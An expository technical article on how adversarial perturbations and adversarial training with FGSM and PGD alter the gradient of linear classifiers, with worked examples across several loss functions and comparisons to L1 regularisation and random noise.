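# How adversarial perturbations change the training gradient of linear classifiers

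## Linear classifiers, their training gradient and the attacks on them

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. Logistic regression and the support vector machine are the best-known examples. The weights are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that most quickly lowers a loss function, a measure of how badly the classifier does on the training examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier do worse on it. Because the gradient depends on the training inputs, perturbing them changes the gradient and can lead to different final weights.

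Adversarial training deliberately perturbs each training example before computing the gradient, in the hope that such perturbations will no longer fool the classifier. The resulting change in the gradient is hard to write down for a deep network but takes a few lines of algebra for a linear classifier.

### The score margin and the loss

Ren and MacKay (2019) give the standard set-up. An input x is a list of d numbers, its features. The classifier has a weight vector w and an intercept b, computes the score w·x + b, and predicts the sign of that score. The label y, the correct answer, is +1 or −1. With this coding a single number tells how the classifier does on an example, the score margin

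m = y(w·x + b),

which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Take w = (2, −1), b = 0 and the input x = (1, 0.5). The score is 1.5, so the score margin is 1.5 if the true label is +1 and −1.5 if it is −1.

Practitioners minimise a surrogate loss ℓ(m), a convex function of the score margin m, instead of the number of errors. Ren and MacKay argue against minimising the error count because doing so is computationally difficult and because the count cannot distinguish between two classifiers with the same accuracy. Since ℓ depends only on m, *Supervised Classification* (2017) plots the common choices of ℓ on one axis.

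The gradient follows from the chain rule. Raising the weight w_i by a tiny amount raises m by y·x_i times that amount, and the loss then changes at the rate ℓ′(m). Writing s(m) = −ℓ′(m) for the loss slope, the clean gradient with respect to the weights is

−s(m)·y·x,

and a descent step with step size η replaces w by w + η·s(m)·y·x. Every example therefore moves the weights along its own input, towards x if the label is +1 and away from it if the label is −1. The slope sets how far. The choice of loss enters the update only through s.

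| Loss | ℓ(m) | Slope s(m) | s(−2) | s(0) | s(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if m < 1, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Linear | −m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | ½(1 − m)² | 1 − m | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The logistic slope is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong label. In the example above with y = +1, it is 1/(1 + e^1.5), about 0.18, so the step adds 0.18η to the first weight and 0.09η to the second. Cesa-Bianchi (2026) derives the same update in *Logistic regression and surrogate loss functions*.

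The slope of the exponential loss is unbounded, so one badly misclassified example can dominate a step. The linear loss gives every example the same weight regardless of its margin, but it has no minimum, which limits its use to analysis. Only the squared loss has a slope that turns negative above m = 1, where a descent step lowers the margin of an example that the classifier already gets right.

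Authors scale the losses differently. Cesa-Bianchi uses base-2 logarithms, which multiplies the slope by about 1.44, and omits the ½ from the squared loss, which doubles its slope. Adjusting the step size can compensate for either factor. The hinge loss has no derivative at its kink, m = 1, so *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) excludes it from its general treatment. The table sets the slope there to 0, though any value from 0 to 1 is a valid subgradient (a slope that keeps a line through the kink below the curve).

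### Feature strength and the learning signal

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes each step on one randomly drawn example or a small random batch. Single steps are noisy, so theorists study their average. The learning signal is the expected step for a step size of 1, E[s(m)·y·x], where E is the average over the data distribution. Its i-th coordinate gives the direction and speed of weight i's average movement.

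How much a feature has to offer needs a measure too. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, first centre each feature by subtracting the midpoint between its two class means. If a feature averages 5 in the positive class and 3 in the negative class, they subtract 4, and the class means become +1 and −1. The feature strength is then

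a_i = E[y·x_i],

half the distance between the class means, which is 1 in this case. The midpoint matters here. It makes a_i the same however common each class is, which subtracting the overall average would not do. A negative a_i belongs to a feature that runs higher in the negative class. The strength also carries the feature's units, so a_i and the size of a perturbation in that feature are directly comparable.

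At the start of training from w = 0 and b = 0, the score margin is 0 for every example. All examples then share the slope s(0), which comes out of the average:

E[s(0)·y·x] = s(0)·E[y·x] = s(0)·a.

The first expected step is therefore proportional to the vector of feature strengths, with a factor of ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the other four losses. Once the weights are no longer zero, s(m) differs between examples and depends on the same features that it multiplies, so this simple form no longer holds.

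### The attacker's budget

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines an attack model as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. This set usually contains every shift δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most a budget ε, so the choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single feature, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so a large change to one feature leaves less of the budget for the rest.

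*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates the ℓ∞ budget by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change if every pixel changes by less than that. But a linear classifier's score can still change substantially, because the small changes add up. If the weights have average magnitude 0.1, then shifts of size ε in 1,000 features can change the score by 100ε.

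The dual norm makes this exact. A shift δ changes a linear score by w·δ, whatever x is, and the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest value that w·δ can take over all shifts of size at most 1. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, works out both cases for an attacker who wants to lower the score:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, Hölder's inequality gives w·δ ≥ −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The shift δ = −ε·sign(w) reaches that bound, since each feature then contributes −ε|w_i|. The dual of ℓ∞ is therefore ℓ1.
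- Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy inequality gives w·δ ≥ −ε‖w‖₂, and δ = −ε·w/‖w‖₂ reaches it. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

For an example with label −1, the attacker wants a higher score, so both shifts change sign. For either label, the score margin falls by ε‖w‖∗. With w = (2, −1), y = +1 and ε = 0.25, the ℓ∞ attacker moves the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75), and the margin drops from 1.5 to 0.75. An ℓ2 attacker with the same ε reduces it only to about 0.94.

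The geometric margin of an example is its distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs with score 0. For a correctly classified example it equals m/‖w‖∗, which is 0.5 here in the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.67 in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker can change the prediction once ε exceeds this distance. Doubling w and b doubles every score margin but leaves every geometric margin unchanged.

### FGSM and PGD

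Both standard attacks work on any model whose loss has a gradient with respect to the input. For a linear classifier, that gradient is −s(m)·y·w, so it is always parallel to the weight vector.

The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. They replace the loss by its straight-line approximation around x and solve for the best shift within an ℓ∞ budget, which gives

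x + ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x.

This costs one gradient computation. Under an ℓ2 budget the corresponding step, as Chan gives it, is ε·g/‖g‖₂.

The iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point and move by a step size α along its sign.
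3. Project back into the budget. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value; under ℓ2 it means shortening the total shift to length ε if it has grown longer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The "descent" in PGD's name refers to the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced PGD's forerunner, the basic iterative method, which changes each pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 at every step. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a rule of thumb meant to let the attack reach the edge of the box without too much computation. Mądry and colleagues added the random start. They used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 for training on CIFAR-10, a set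 of small colour photographs.

### Adversarial training and the robust loss

The robust loss of an example is the largest loss that any shift within the budget can produce:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)).

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average robust loss. Mądry and colleagues describe this as an inner maximisation (attack the current classifier) inside an outer minimisation (train against the attack). For a linear classifier and a loss ℓ that never rises with m, the inner problem has an exact solution in terms of the dual norm, which makes the robust loss ℓ(m − ε‖w‖∗). *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this form for logistic regression under an ℓ∞ budget, and differentiating it gives the perturbed gradient in closed form.

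In practice, the training loop draws an example, attacks it with FGSM or PGD at the current weights, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed input. It is not obvious that this lowers the robust loss, because the worst-case perturbation depends on the weights and the step ignores that dependence. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for continuously differentiable losses, the gradient at an exact worst-case perturbation gives a descent direction for the robust loss. They also acknowledge that their own networks violate the theorem's assumptions.

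In one variant of the training loop, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the clean loss and the FGSM loss with equal weight, and regenerated the perturbed examples as the model changed. Regenerating them is part of the method, because training on fixed perturbations is a different problem.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Machine-learning papers use the word "bias" for unrelated things, sometimes on the same page.

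Authors often drop the intercept b from the notation by adding a constant feature equal to 1, whose weight then serves as b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions this device. An attacker cannot shift the constant feature, so ‖w‖∗ must not include b.

Gradient bias is the expected perturbed gradient minus the expected clean gradient at the same weights. Much like bias in statistics, it is a systematic error that more data does not average away. It is an error only relative to the clean loss. If the goal is to lower the robust loss, the correct gradient is the perturbed one at the worst-case shift.

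Implicit bias is a property of a training algorithm. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, considers linearly separable data with more features than examples, where infinitely many directions of w label all of the training data correctly. The loss alone does not determine which of these directions training reaches, but gradient descent converges to a particular one. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) identifies this direction for logistic regression. Vardi's survey also uses "bias terms" to mean intercepts when it discusses networks without them. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses "bias" for extra terms that perturbations add to the equation for the best linear classifier. From here on, b is always "the intercept", and the other two senses of "bias"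 keep their adjectives.

### Who perturbs the input

In adversarial training, the defender runs the attack. The defender knows the weights and labels, and perturbs the training inputs in order to change the gradient. Kurakin and colleagues study an attacker who attacks a finished model. The model's weights are fixed by then, so this attacker causes errors but affects no gradient. A third party could also tamper with the training data before the defender sees it, but would usually have to choose the perturbations without knowing the weights at each later step. The gradient formula is the same for a given perturbation, whoever made it. The defender's perturbations differ from the third party's in that they can be updated as the weights change, and in that the defender wants the resulting change in the classifier rather than being harmed by it.

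### Kinds of evidence

Algebra on a single example holds for any data and any weights, but it covers only one step. Describing an average step requires assumptions about the data; Chalasani and colleagues, for instance, assume a group of features that is independent of the others given the label. Convergence theorems describe the limit of training, mostly for linearly separable data, but training may not get close to that limit in any realistic time. Work on high-dimensional limits describes the path as well as the end point, but it assumes random data from a specified distribution. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026), for example, follows SGD on such data under an ℓ2 budget. Experiments need none of these assumptions and can include deep networks, but their results are harder to interpret. The same paper lists the learning-rate schedule, training time, weight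 decay and early stopping among the settings to which adversarial training is unusually sensitive, so a difference between two trained classifiers may not come from the perturbations alone.

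## The exact gradient on one perturbed example

For a loss that falls as the score margin rises, the worst-case shifts derived above become, with the label included,

- δ* = −εy·sgn(w) under an ℓ∞ budget,
- δ* = −εy·w/‖w‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget,

where sgn takes the sign of each weight separately. As before, the score margin falls to m − ε‖w‖∗. The input x appears in neither formula, so at given weights every positive example moves by the same vector and every negative example by its opposite. The shifts are also the same for every loss that decreases with m.

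The gradient now takes one substitution. Put x + δ* in place of x in the clean gradient −s(m)·y·x. The slope then takes its value at the lower margin, and y·δ* equals −ε·sgn(w) because y² = 1. The result, which Chalasani and colleagues prove as a lemma, is the ℓ∞ perturbed gradient

−s(m − ε‖w‖₁)·(yx − ε·sgn(w)).

For an ℓ2 budget, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁ and w/‖w‖₂ replaces sgn(w). *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) gives the ℓ2 formula for single-index models, a wider family whose output depends on the input only through one weighted sum. The gradient for the intercept is −s(m − ε‖w‖∗)·y, so an attack changes it only through the slope s.

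### Reweighting and shrinkage

Write m′ for the margin after the attack. Subtracting the clean descent step from the perturbed one leaves

[s(m′) − s(m)]·yx − ε·s(m′)·sgn(w).

The part with the bracket is the reweighting term. For a convex loss the slope never falls as the margin drops, so this term lengthens the clean step without turning it. The remaining part is the shrinkage term, which pushes every non-zero weight towards zero by the same amount. (These signs are for steps. The gradient bias averages the difference between gradients, so its signs are the opposite.)

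Suppose an example has yx = (1, 0.1), where the first feature is strong evidence for the correct label and the second is weak evidence. Let w = (1, 0.5), b = 0 and ε = 0.3, with the logistic loss.

1. The score margin is 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, where the slope is 0.259. The clean step is (0.259, 0.026).
2. The attack lowers the margin by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, to 0.60, where the slope is 0.354.
3. Reweighting adds (0.354 − 0.259)·(1, 0.1) = (0.095, 0.010).
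4. Shrinkage adds −0.3 × 0.354 = −0.106 to each weight.
5. The perturbed step is (0.248, −0.071), summed before rounding.

The strong feature's weight grows almost as fast as before, but the weak feature's weight now falls. Reweighting the example could not have prevented this, because the slope scales both coordinates equally. Whenever the slope is positive, the step on a non-zero weight w_i has the same sign as yx_i − ε·sgn(w_i), which is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for the weak feature.

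At a smaller budget of ε = 0.1, the step is (0.260, 0). The weak feature's weight gets no update from this example. Unlike at the larger budget, the strong feature's weight gets a very slightly larger update than on the clean input, because reweighting increases the update more than shrinkage reduces it.

With an ℓ2 attacker at ε = 0.3, the step is (0.240, −0.011). Shrinkage is now proportional to each weight, so the smaller weight gets half as much shrinkage as the larger one, and its step only just changes sign.

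One could also split the gradient by multiplying the shrinkage term by the clean slope s(m) and counting the leftover −ε·[s(m′) − s(m)]·sgn(w) as reweighting. Shrinkage in the example would then be −0.078 per weight instead of −0.106. The total would not change, but reweighting would no longer be parallel to the clean step.

### The other losses

With the same example, weights and ℓ∞ budget, the other four losses give these steps:

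| Loss | Slope before and after | Clean step | Reweighting | Shrinkage | Perturbed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0, 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (−0.3, −0.3) | (0.7, −0.2) |
| Exponential | 0.350, 0.549 | (0.350, 0.035) | (0.199, 0.020) | (−0.165, −0.165) | (0.384, −0.110) |
| Linear | 1, 1 | (1, 0.1) | (0, 0) | (−0.3, −0.3) | (0.7, −0.2) |
| Squared | −0.05, −0.5 | (−0.05, −0.005) | (−0.45, −0.045) | (−0.15, −0.15) | (−0.65, −0.2) |

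Under the hinge loss, the clean example has no influence because its margin is above 1. The attack lowers its margin below 1, so the example counts at full weight. This happens to every example whose clean margin is between 1 and 1 + ε‖w‖₁. If the clean margin is below 1, the slope is 1 with or without the attack, so the attack only adds shrinkage. The step is zero in both cases when the clean margin is above 1 + ε‖w‖₁.

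With the exponential loss, the attack multiplies every example's slope by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖₁), which is 1.57 here, so the relative weights of the examples don't change. They don't change with the linear loss either, because its slope is constant. The logistic loss behaves like the linear loss on badly misclassified examples, where its slope is already close to 1, and like the exponential loss on confidently correct ones.

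These closed forms also apply to the linear last layer of a deep network when the attacker perturbs that layer's input instead of the original input. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives the hinge and logistic versions for this setting and trains with the logistic one.

The squared loss breaks the pattern because it rises again once m exceeds 1. An attacker gains most by pushing the score further from its target, the label, on whichever side it already lies. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that the worst-case squared error is (|residual| + ε‖w‖∗)². In the notation used here the robust loss is

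½(|1 − m| + ε‖w‖∗)².

The example has margin m = 1.05, just above the target of 1. The attacker raises the margin to 1.5, which gives an error of 0.5, because lowering it to 0.6 would give an error of only 0.4. The perturbed input satisfies yx′ = (1.3, 0.4), and the step on the strong feature is thirteen times as large as the clean step. Shrinkage still points towards zero even though the attacker has reversed direction, because the slope is also negative.

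### Danskin's theorem

The derivation above ignores the dependence of δ* on w. This doesn't change the gradient here, since differentiating the robust loss ℓ(m − ε‖w‖₁) directly gives the same formula. Danskin's theorem gives the general reason.

Danskin's theorem, as Mądry and colleagues state it, assumes that the set of allowed shifts is compact (for the budgets here, closed and bounded) and that the loss has a gradient in the weights that is continuous in both the weights and the shift δ. If exactly one shift δ* maximises the loss, then the robust loss is differentiable and its gradient is the ordinary gradient at x + δ*. If several shifts tie, the robust loss changes in each direction in weight space at the largest rate that any of the tied shifts produces.

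Under an ℓ∞ budget, a small change in non-zero weights does not alter their signs, so δ* does not change. Under an ℓ2 budget, δ* rotates as w rotates. But δ* already minimizes y·w·δ over the ball, so a small rotation changes the score margin only to second order.

Goodfellow and colleagues raise a related concern about FGSM. The sign function's derivative is zero or undefined, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change with the weights. With an exact attack on a linear classifier, there is no first-order response to account for. The concern matters more for deep networks, where the attack is approximate. Goodfellow and colleagues tried differentiable perturbations there, such as small rotations, and found a much weaker regularising effect. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also warns that Danskin's theorem does not strictly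 apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately.

For a linear classifier under an exact attack, then, the perturbed gradient is the true gradient of the robust loss wherever that gradient exists.

### The kink at zero weights

At w = 0 the score equals b for every input, so every allowed perturbation is a worst case. The robust loss is not differentiable there.

For losses that are convex in the weights, Danskin's theorem still gives an answer. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states it, the subgradients are all the weighted averages of the gradients at tied shifts. Under an ℓ∞ budget, with a decreasing loss that is differentiable at the margin yb, they are the vectors

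−s(yb)·(yx − εv), where each entry of v lies anywhere between −1 and 1.

If every feature of x is at most ε in absolute value, zero is among these vectors, so w = 0 minimises the robust loss on this example when the intercept is held fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues find the budget at which this happens for a whole dataset in linear regression. With an ℓ∞ budget, the robust loss also has a kink wherever any weight is zero, whereas with an ℓ2 budget it has one only where all the weights are zero.

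Software has to pick one subgradient of |w_i| at w_i = 0. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* uses 0, as PyTorch does, and starts training from w = 0, so the first step is the same as in clean training. This choice can raise the robust loss. With a single feature, yx = 0.1, no intercept, ε = 0.3 and the logistic loss, the robust loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.1w + 0.3|w|)), which is smallest at w = 0. Yet with a step size of 1, the first step moves the weight to 0.05, and the next moves it to about −0.05. At a constant step size, the weight keeps jumping back and forth across zero.

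The descent guarantee that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem does not hold when more than one perturbation maximises the loss. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher gives the counterexample wδ, with δ between −1 and 1. Its maximum over δ is |w|, which is smallest at w = 0. Every δ is a maximiser there, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step moves w away from the minimum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) made this correction.

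*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* proposes a replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster than PGD training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. PGD training remained better for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and the paper does not explain why.

For a linear classifier with a convex loss, the problem is milder because every maximiser still gives a valid subgradient. Subgradient descent then converges under standard conditions if the step size shrinks suitably. Sabelli instead avoids the kink by starting from non-zero weights and ending the analysis at the first point where Danskin's theorem fails.

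### Comparison with an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, which discourages large weights. The robust loss under an ℓ∞ budget contains the same norm, but inside the loss function:

- with the penalty, the loss is ℓ(m) + λ‖w‖₁ and the step is s(m)·yx − λ·sgn(w);
- with the attack, the loss is ℓ(m − ε‖w‖₁) and the step is s(m′)·yx − ε·s(m′)·sgn(w).

Goodfellow and colleagues made this comparison for logistic regression. (Their printed formula multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which is correct only for positive examples. Chalasani and colleagues give the general form.) The attack shrinks the weights as an L1 penalty would, with a coefficient λ = ε·s(m′) that differs between examples and changes during training. In the worked example, λ is 0.106. Multiplying the weights by 5 raises m′ to 3 and reduces λ to 0.014. Multiplying them by 10 reduces λ to below 0.001. A fixed penalty with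 λ = 0.106 would still subtract 0.106 from each weight at every step.

Because s(m′) multiplies every term in the gradient, the whole step shrinks as s(m′) shrinks, including the pull towards the correct label. With a fixed penalty, only the pull shrinks, so the penalty eventually stops the weights from growing. Under the attack, scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss on any example with m′ above zero.

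The effective penalty fades only if the example's geometric margin exceeds ε. The margin here is 0.7, so at ε = 0.8 the attacked example is misclassified. Scaling up the weights then makes m′ more negative, which pushes the slope towards 1 and the effective penalty towards ε. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly caution that a model that underfits will underfit more under adversarial training.

They also call the L1 penalty more "worst case" than the attack. This holds exactly for the logistic and hinge losses when λ = ε. Their slopes never exceed 1 in magnitude, so an attack that lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ adds at most ε‖w‖₁ to the loss, which is the amount the penalty adds. In the worked example, the robust loss is 0.44 and the penalised loss is 0.75. The penalty overstates the attack's effect even more with more than two classes, because it counts each class's score as if it could be attacked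 separately, while a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights.

As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues report that maxout networks (networks whose units output the largest of several linear functions) trained well on MNIST under attacks with ε = 0.25. With an L1 coefficient λ of only 0.0025 on the first layer, the networks stayed above 5% training error, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. But ε and λ are on different scales, so the hundredfold gap is less striking than it looks. In a linear model, ε is multiplied by the slope, and an average slope of 0.01 would make that product equal to λ. The networks were also nonlinear, so the experiment is at most consistent with the algebra.

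With the squared loss, the adversarial term does not disappear on well-fitted examples. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula expands to the squared residual, plus 2ε‖w‖₁ times the absolute residual, plus ε²‖w‖₁², and the last term remains even when the fit is perfect. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients and ten variables, they found that ℓ∞ adversarial training produced almost the same coefficients as the Lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty) as the strength of each method varied.

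### Random noise

Random noise of the same size changes the average gradient far less. If the noise ξ has mean zero and is independent of the example, w·ξ averages to zero and the expected score margin stays at m. For a smooth loss, the terms proportional to ε cancel in the average gradient, leaving a change of order ε².

If each feature in the worked example shifts by +0.3 or −0.3 at random, two of the four combinations raise the margin and make the example easier. The average step is (0.247, 0.018), so the weak feature's step stays positive. The strong feature's step happens to be about as large as under attack, because ε = 0.3 is large enough for second-order effects to matter. At ε = 0.03, the attack still lowers the weak feature's step by 0.007, while noise lowers it by less than 0.0001.

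The attack moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, whereas independent random shifts of ±ε typically move it by about ε‖w‖₂, and the gap widens as features are added. In the earlier example of 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the attack moves the score by 100ε and noise moves it by about 3ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks on noisy MNIST images. The networks misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples after training with ±ε noise and 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε. The error rate was 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% after adversarial training.

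### Clipping to a valid range

Images limit the attacker further, because a pixel scaled to [0, 1] cannot leave that interval. Each feature then has its own budget r_i. If the attack lowers the pixel, r_i is the smaller of ε and x_i; if it raises the pixel, r_i is the smaller of ε and 1 − x_i. Since the features still contribute separately to the score, the same argument gives the perturbed gradient for weight i:

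−s(m − Σ_j r_j|w_j|)·(yx_i − r_i·sgn(w_i)).

The sum replaces ε‖w‖₁, and r_i depends on the pixel, the label and the sign of the weight. Clipping an FGSM image therefore still gives the exact worst case under an ℓ∞ budget. Clipping generally does not give the worst case under an ℓ2 budget, because it can leave some of the budget unused when the attacker could apply it to other pixels.

If the worked example is a positive one with x = (1, 0.1) and pixels must stay in [0, 1], the attacker can lower the weak feature by only 0.1. The perturbed input is (0.7, 0) and the step is (0.232, 0), so the weak feature's component becomes zero instead of changing sign. With a decreasing loss, no attack within this range can make a positive example lower any weight or a negative example raise one, because the perturbed pixels cannot be negative. An attack can then reverse a feature's learning signal only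 by shifting the balance between the two classes' contributions. Centring the features makes the valid interval include negative values, so a single example can again produce a step of either sign.

Clipping matters most on data such as MNIST, whose pixels Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially binary. An attack can only brighten a black pixel, and it does so when the pixel's weight and the label have opposite signs. When the signs agree, the pixel stays black and contributes nothing to the gradient, so that example does not shrink the pixel's weight.

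## When one-step and iterative attacks give the same gradient

PGD computes one gradient per step, so 40-step PGD takes about 40 times as much computation as FGSM for each training example. For a binary linear classifier, most of that computation is redundant. The input gradient, −s(m)·y·w, depends on x only through the loss slope s(m). As long as the slope stays positive, moving the input can change the gradient's length but not its direction. FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the signs of the gradient's components, so its length doesn't affect their steps.

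### Why the attacks coincide

The logistic, exponential and linear losses have a positive slope at every margin. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the argument for these losses takes five steps:

1. The sign of the input gradient is −y·sgn(w) at every input.
2. FGSM therefore moves x to x − εy·sgn(w), the worst-case input.
3. PGD from a clean start adds −αy·sgn(w) at each step, and clipping stops each feature at a distance of ε. After K steps, every feature with a non-zero weight has moved by min(Kα, ε).
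4. Once Kα is at least ε, PGD has reached the same input as FGSM.
5. The weight gradient depends only on the perturbed input, the label and the current weights and intercept, so it is the same too.

If two training runs start from the same weights and draw the same examples in the same order, one with FGSM and the other with PGD, they make the same update at step 1, hence at step 2, and so on. They end with the same classifier, apart from rounding. If PGD takes too few steps to reach the budget ε, so that Kα < ε, it is equivalent to FGSM with the smaller budget Kα. These results also hold when pixels are clipped to a valid range.

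Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression. Their classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, and no iterative attack within the same box could have raised the loss further on any of those images. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) prove that FGSM is exact for any smooth convex loss that never increases with the margin. They conclude that PGD, like many later attacks designed for deep networks, reduces to FGSM in this setting.

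A better attack therefore won't speed up slow adversarial training of a linear classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the slowness to the robust loss not being smooth in the weights, which limits gradient descent to a guaranteed error of order 1/√k after k steps. They replace the norm inside the loss with a new variable t, minimise the average of ℓ(m − ρt) for a constant ρ, and require ρt ≥ ε‖w‖∗. The new objective is smooth, and projected gradient descent (on the weights and t, not the inputs) has a guaranteed error of order 1/k.

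The identity also holds under an ℓ2 budget if each step has a fixed length α along the gradient, but the step has to match the shape of the budget. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the one-step objective for linear models with an attack matrix Σ, which lets the attacker perturb inputs further in some directions than in others. Up to a common scaling, the step lowers the margin by ε·wᵀΣw/‖w‖₂, while the largest reduction over the ellipsoid δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε² is ε√(wᵀΣw). The two are equal when Σ is the identity matrix but generally differ otherwise, and more steps can then change the result.

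### Random starts

Suppose the attack starts at a uniformly random point in the box instead of at x. Let u be one feature's starting shift in the attacker's direction, anywhere between −ε and ε. A single step of size α, with α at most 2ε, takes the feature to min(u + α, ε). The step overshoots the edge with probability α/(2ε), and by α/2 on average when it does, so clipping removes α²/(4ε) on average. The mean shift is

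α − α²/(4ε).

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks this way and recommended α = 1.25ε, which gives a mean shift of 0.86ε. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the margin falls by 86ε on average with a standard deviation of only about 0.7ε, so the attack is in effect plain FGSM with a budget of 0.86ε. In the worked example from the previous section, with yx = (1, 0.1), w = (1, 0.5), ε = 0.3 and the logistic loss, the average step on the weights is about (0.251, −0.054), compared with (0.248, −0.071) for the exact attack. The weak feature therefore still loses weight, but about a quarter more slowly than under the exact attack.

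Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, reach a similar equivalence through the length of the perturbation. They prove that its root-mean-square size per feature is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)),

which is 0.89ε at α = 1.25ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. For a linear classifier the mean shift is the better measure, since the random part that adds to the length mostly cancels in the score. The two figures are close enough here to give the same prediction, and the authors tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with early stopping. Training with a random start gave 45.60% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, and plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35%.

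At α = 2ε, the step reaches the edge of the ε-ball from every starting point, so for a binary linear classifier it gives the same perturbation as FGSM. With neural networks, however, Wong and colleagues got 0% accuracy under PGD after training with this step size, a failure they call catastrophic overfitting.

For K steps, Kα replaces α in the formula, and PGD is certain to reach the worst case only when Kα is at least 2ε. The standard settings fall short of that. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, which total 0.4, while 2ε is 0.6. On a linear classifier, a third of the features would stop before the perturbation limit, and the mean shift would be 0.89ε. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2, which total 14, while 2ε is 16, so the mean shift would be 0.98ε. These figures ignore clipping to the valid pixel range.

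A feature whose weight is exactly zero keeps its random starting shift, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. The shift doesn't affect the score, but it adds noise to that weight's update. The noise averages to zero, and each noisy gradient is still a valid subgradient of the robust loss if the other features have reached their worst-case shifts.

Under an ℓ2 budget, a random start gives the perturbation a component perpendicular to w that PGD never removes completely. Near the worst-case perturbation, each step multiplies this component by ε/(ε + α), which is 0.8 for α = ε/4, so a moderately long run makes it negligible.

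With the squared loss, a random start can make the attack move the margin in the wrong direction. In the worked example, both attacks correctly raise the margin from a clean start. But 5 in 12 random starts have a margin below 1, where the slope of the loss has the opposite sign, and from there PGD lowers the margin to 0.6. The step on the weights is then (0.28, −0.08) instead of (−0.65, −0.2), so the strong feature's weight rises when it should fall to reduce the robust loss.

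### Steps without the sign

Some definitions of PGD, such as the one in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), add a multiple of the gradient itself at each step, without taking its sign or normalising it. The length of each step then depends on the length of the gradient, which for the logistic loss is tiny on examples that the classifier gets right with confidence.

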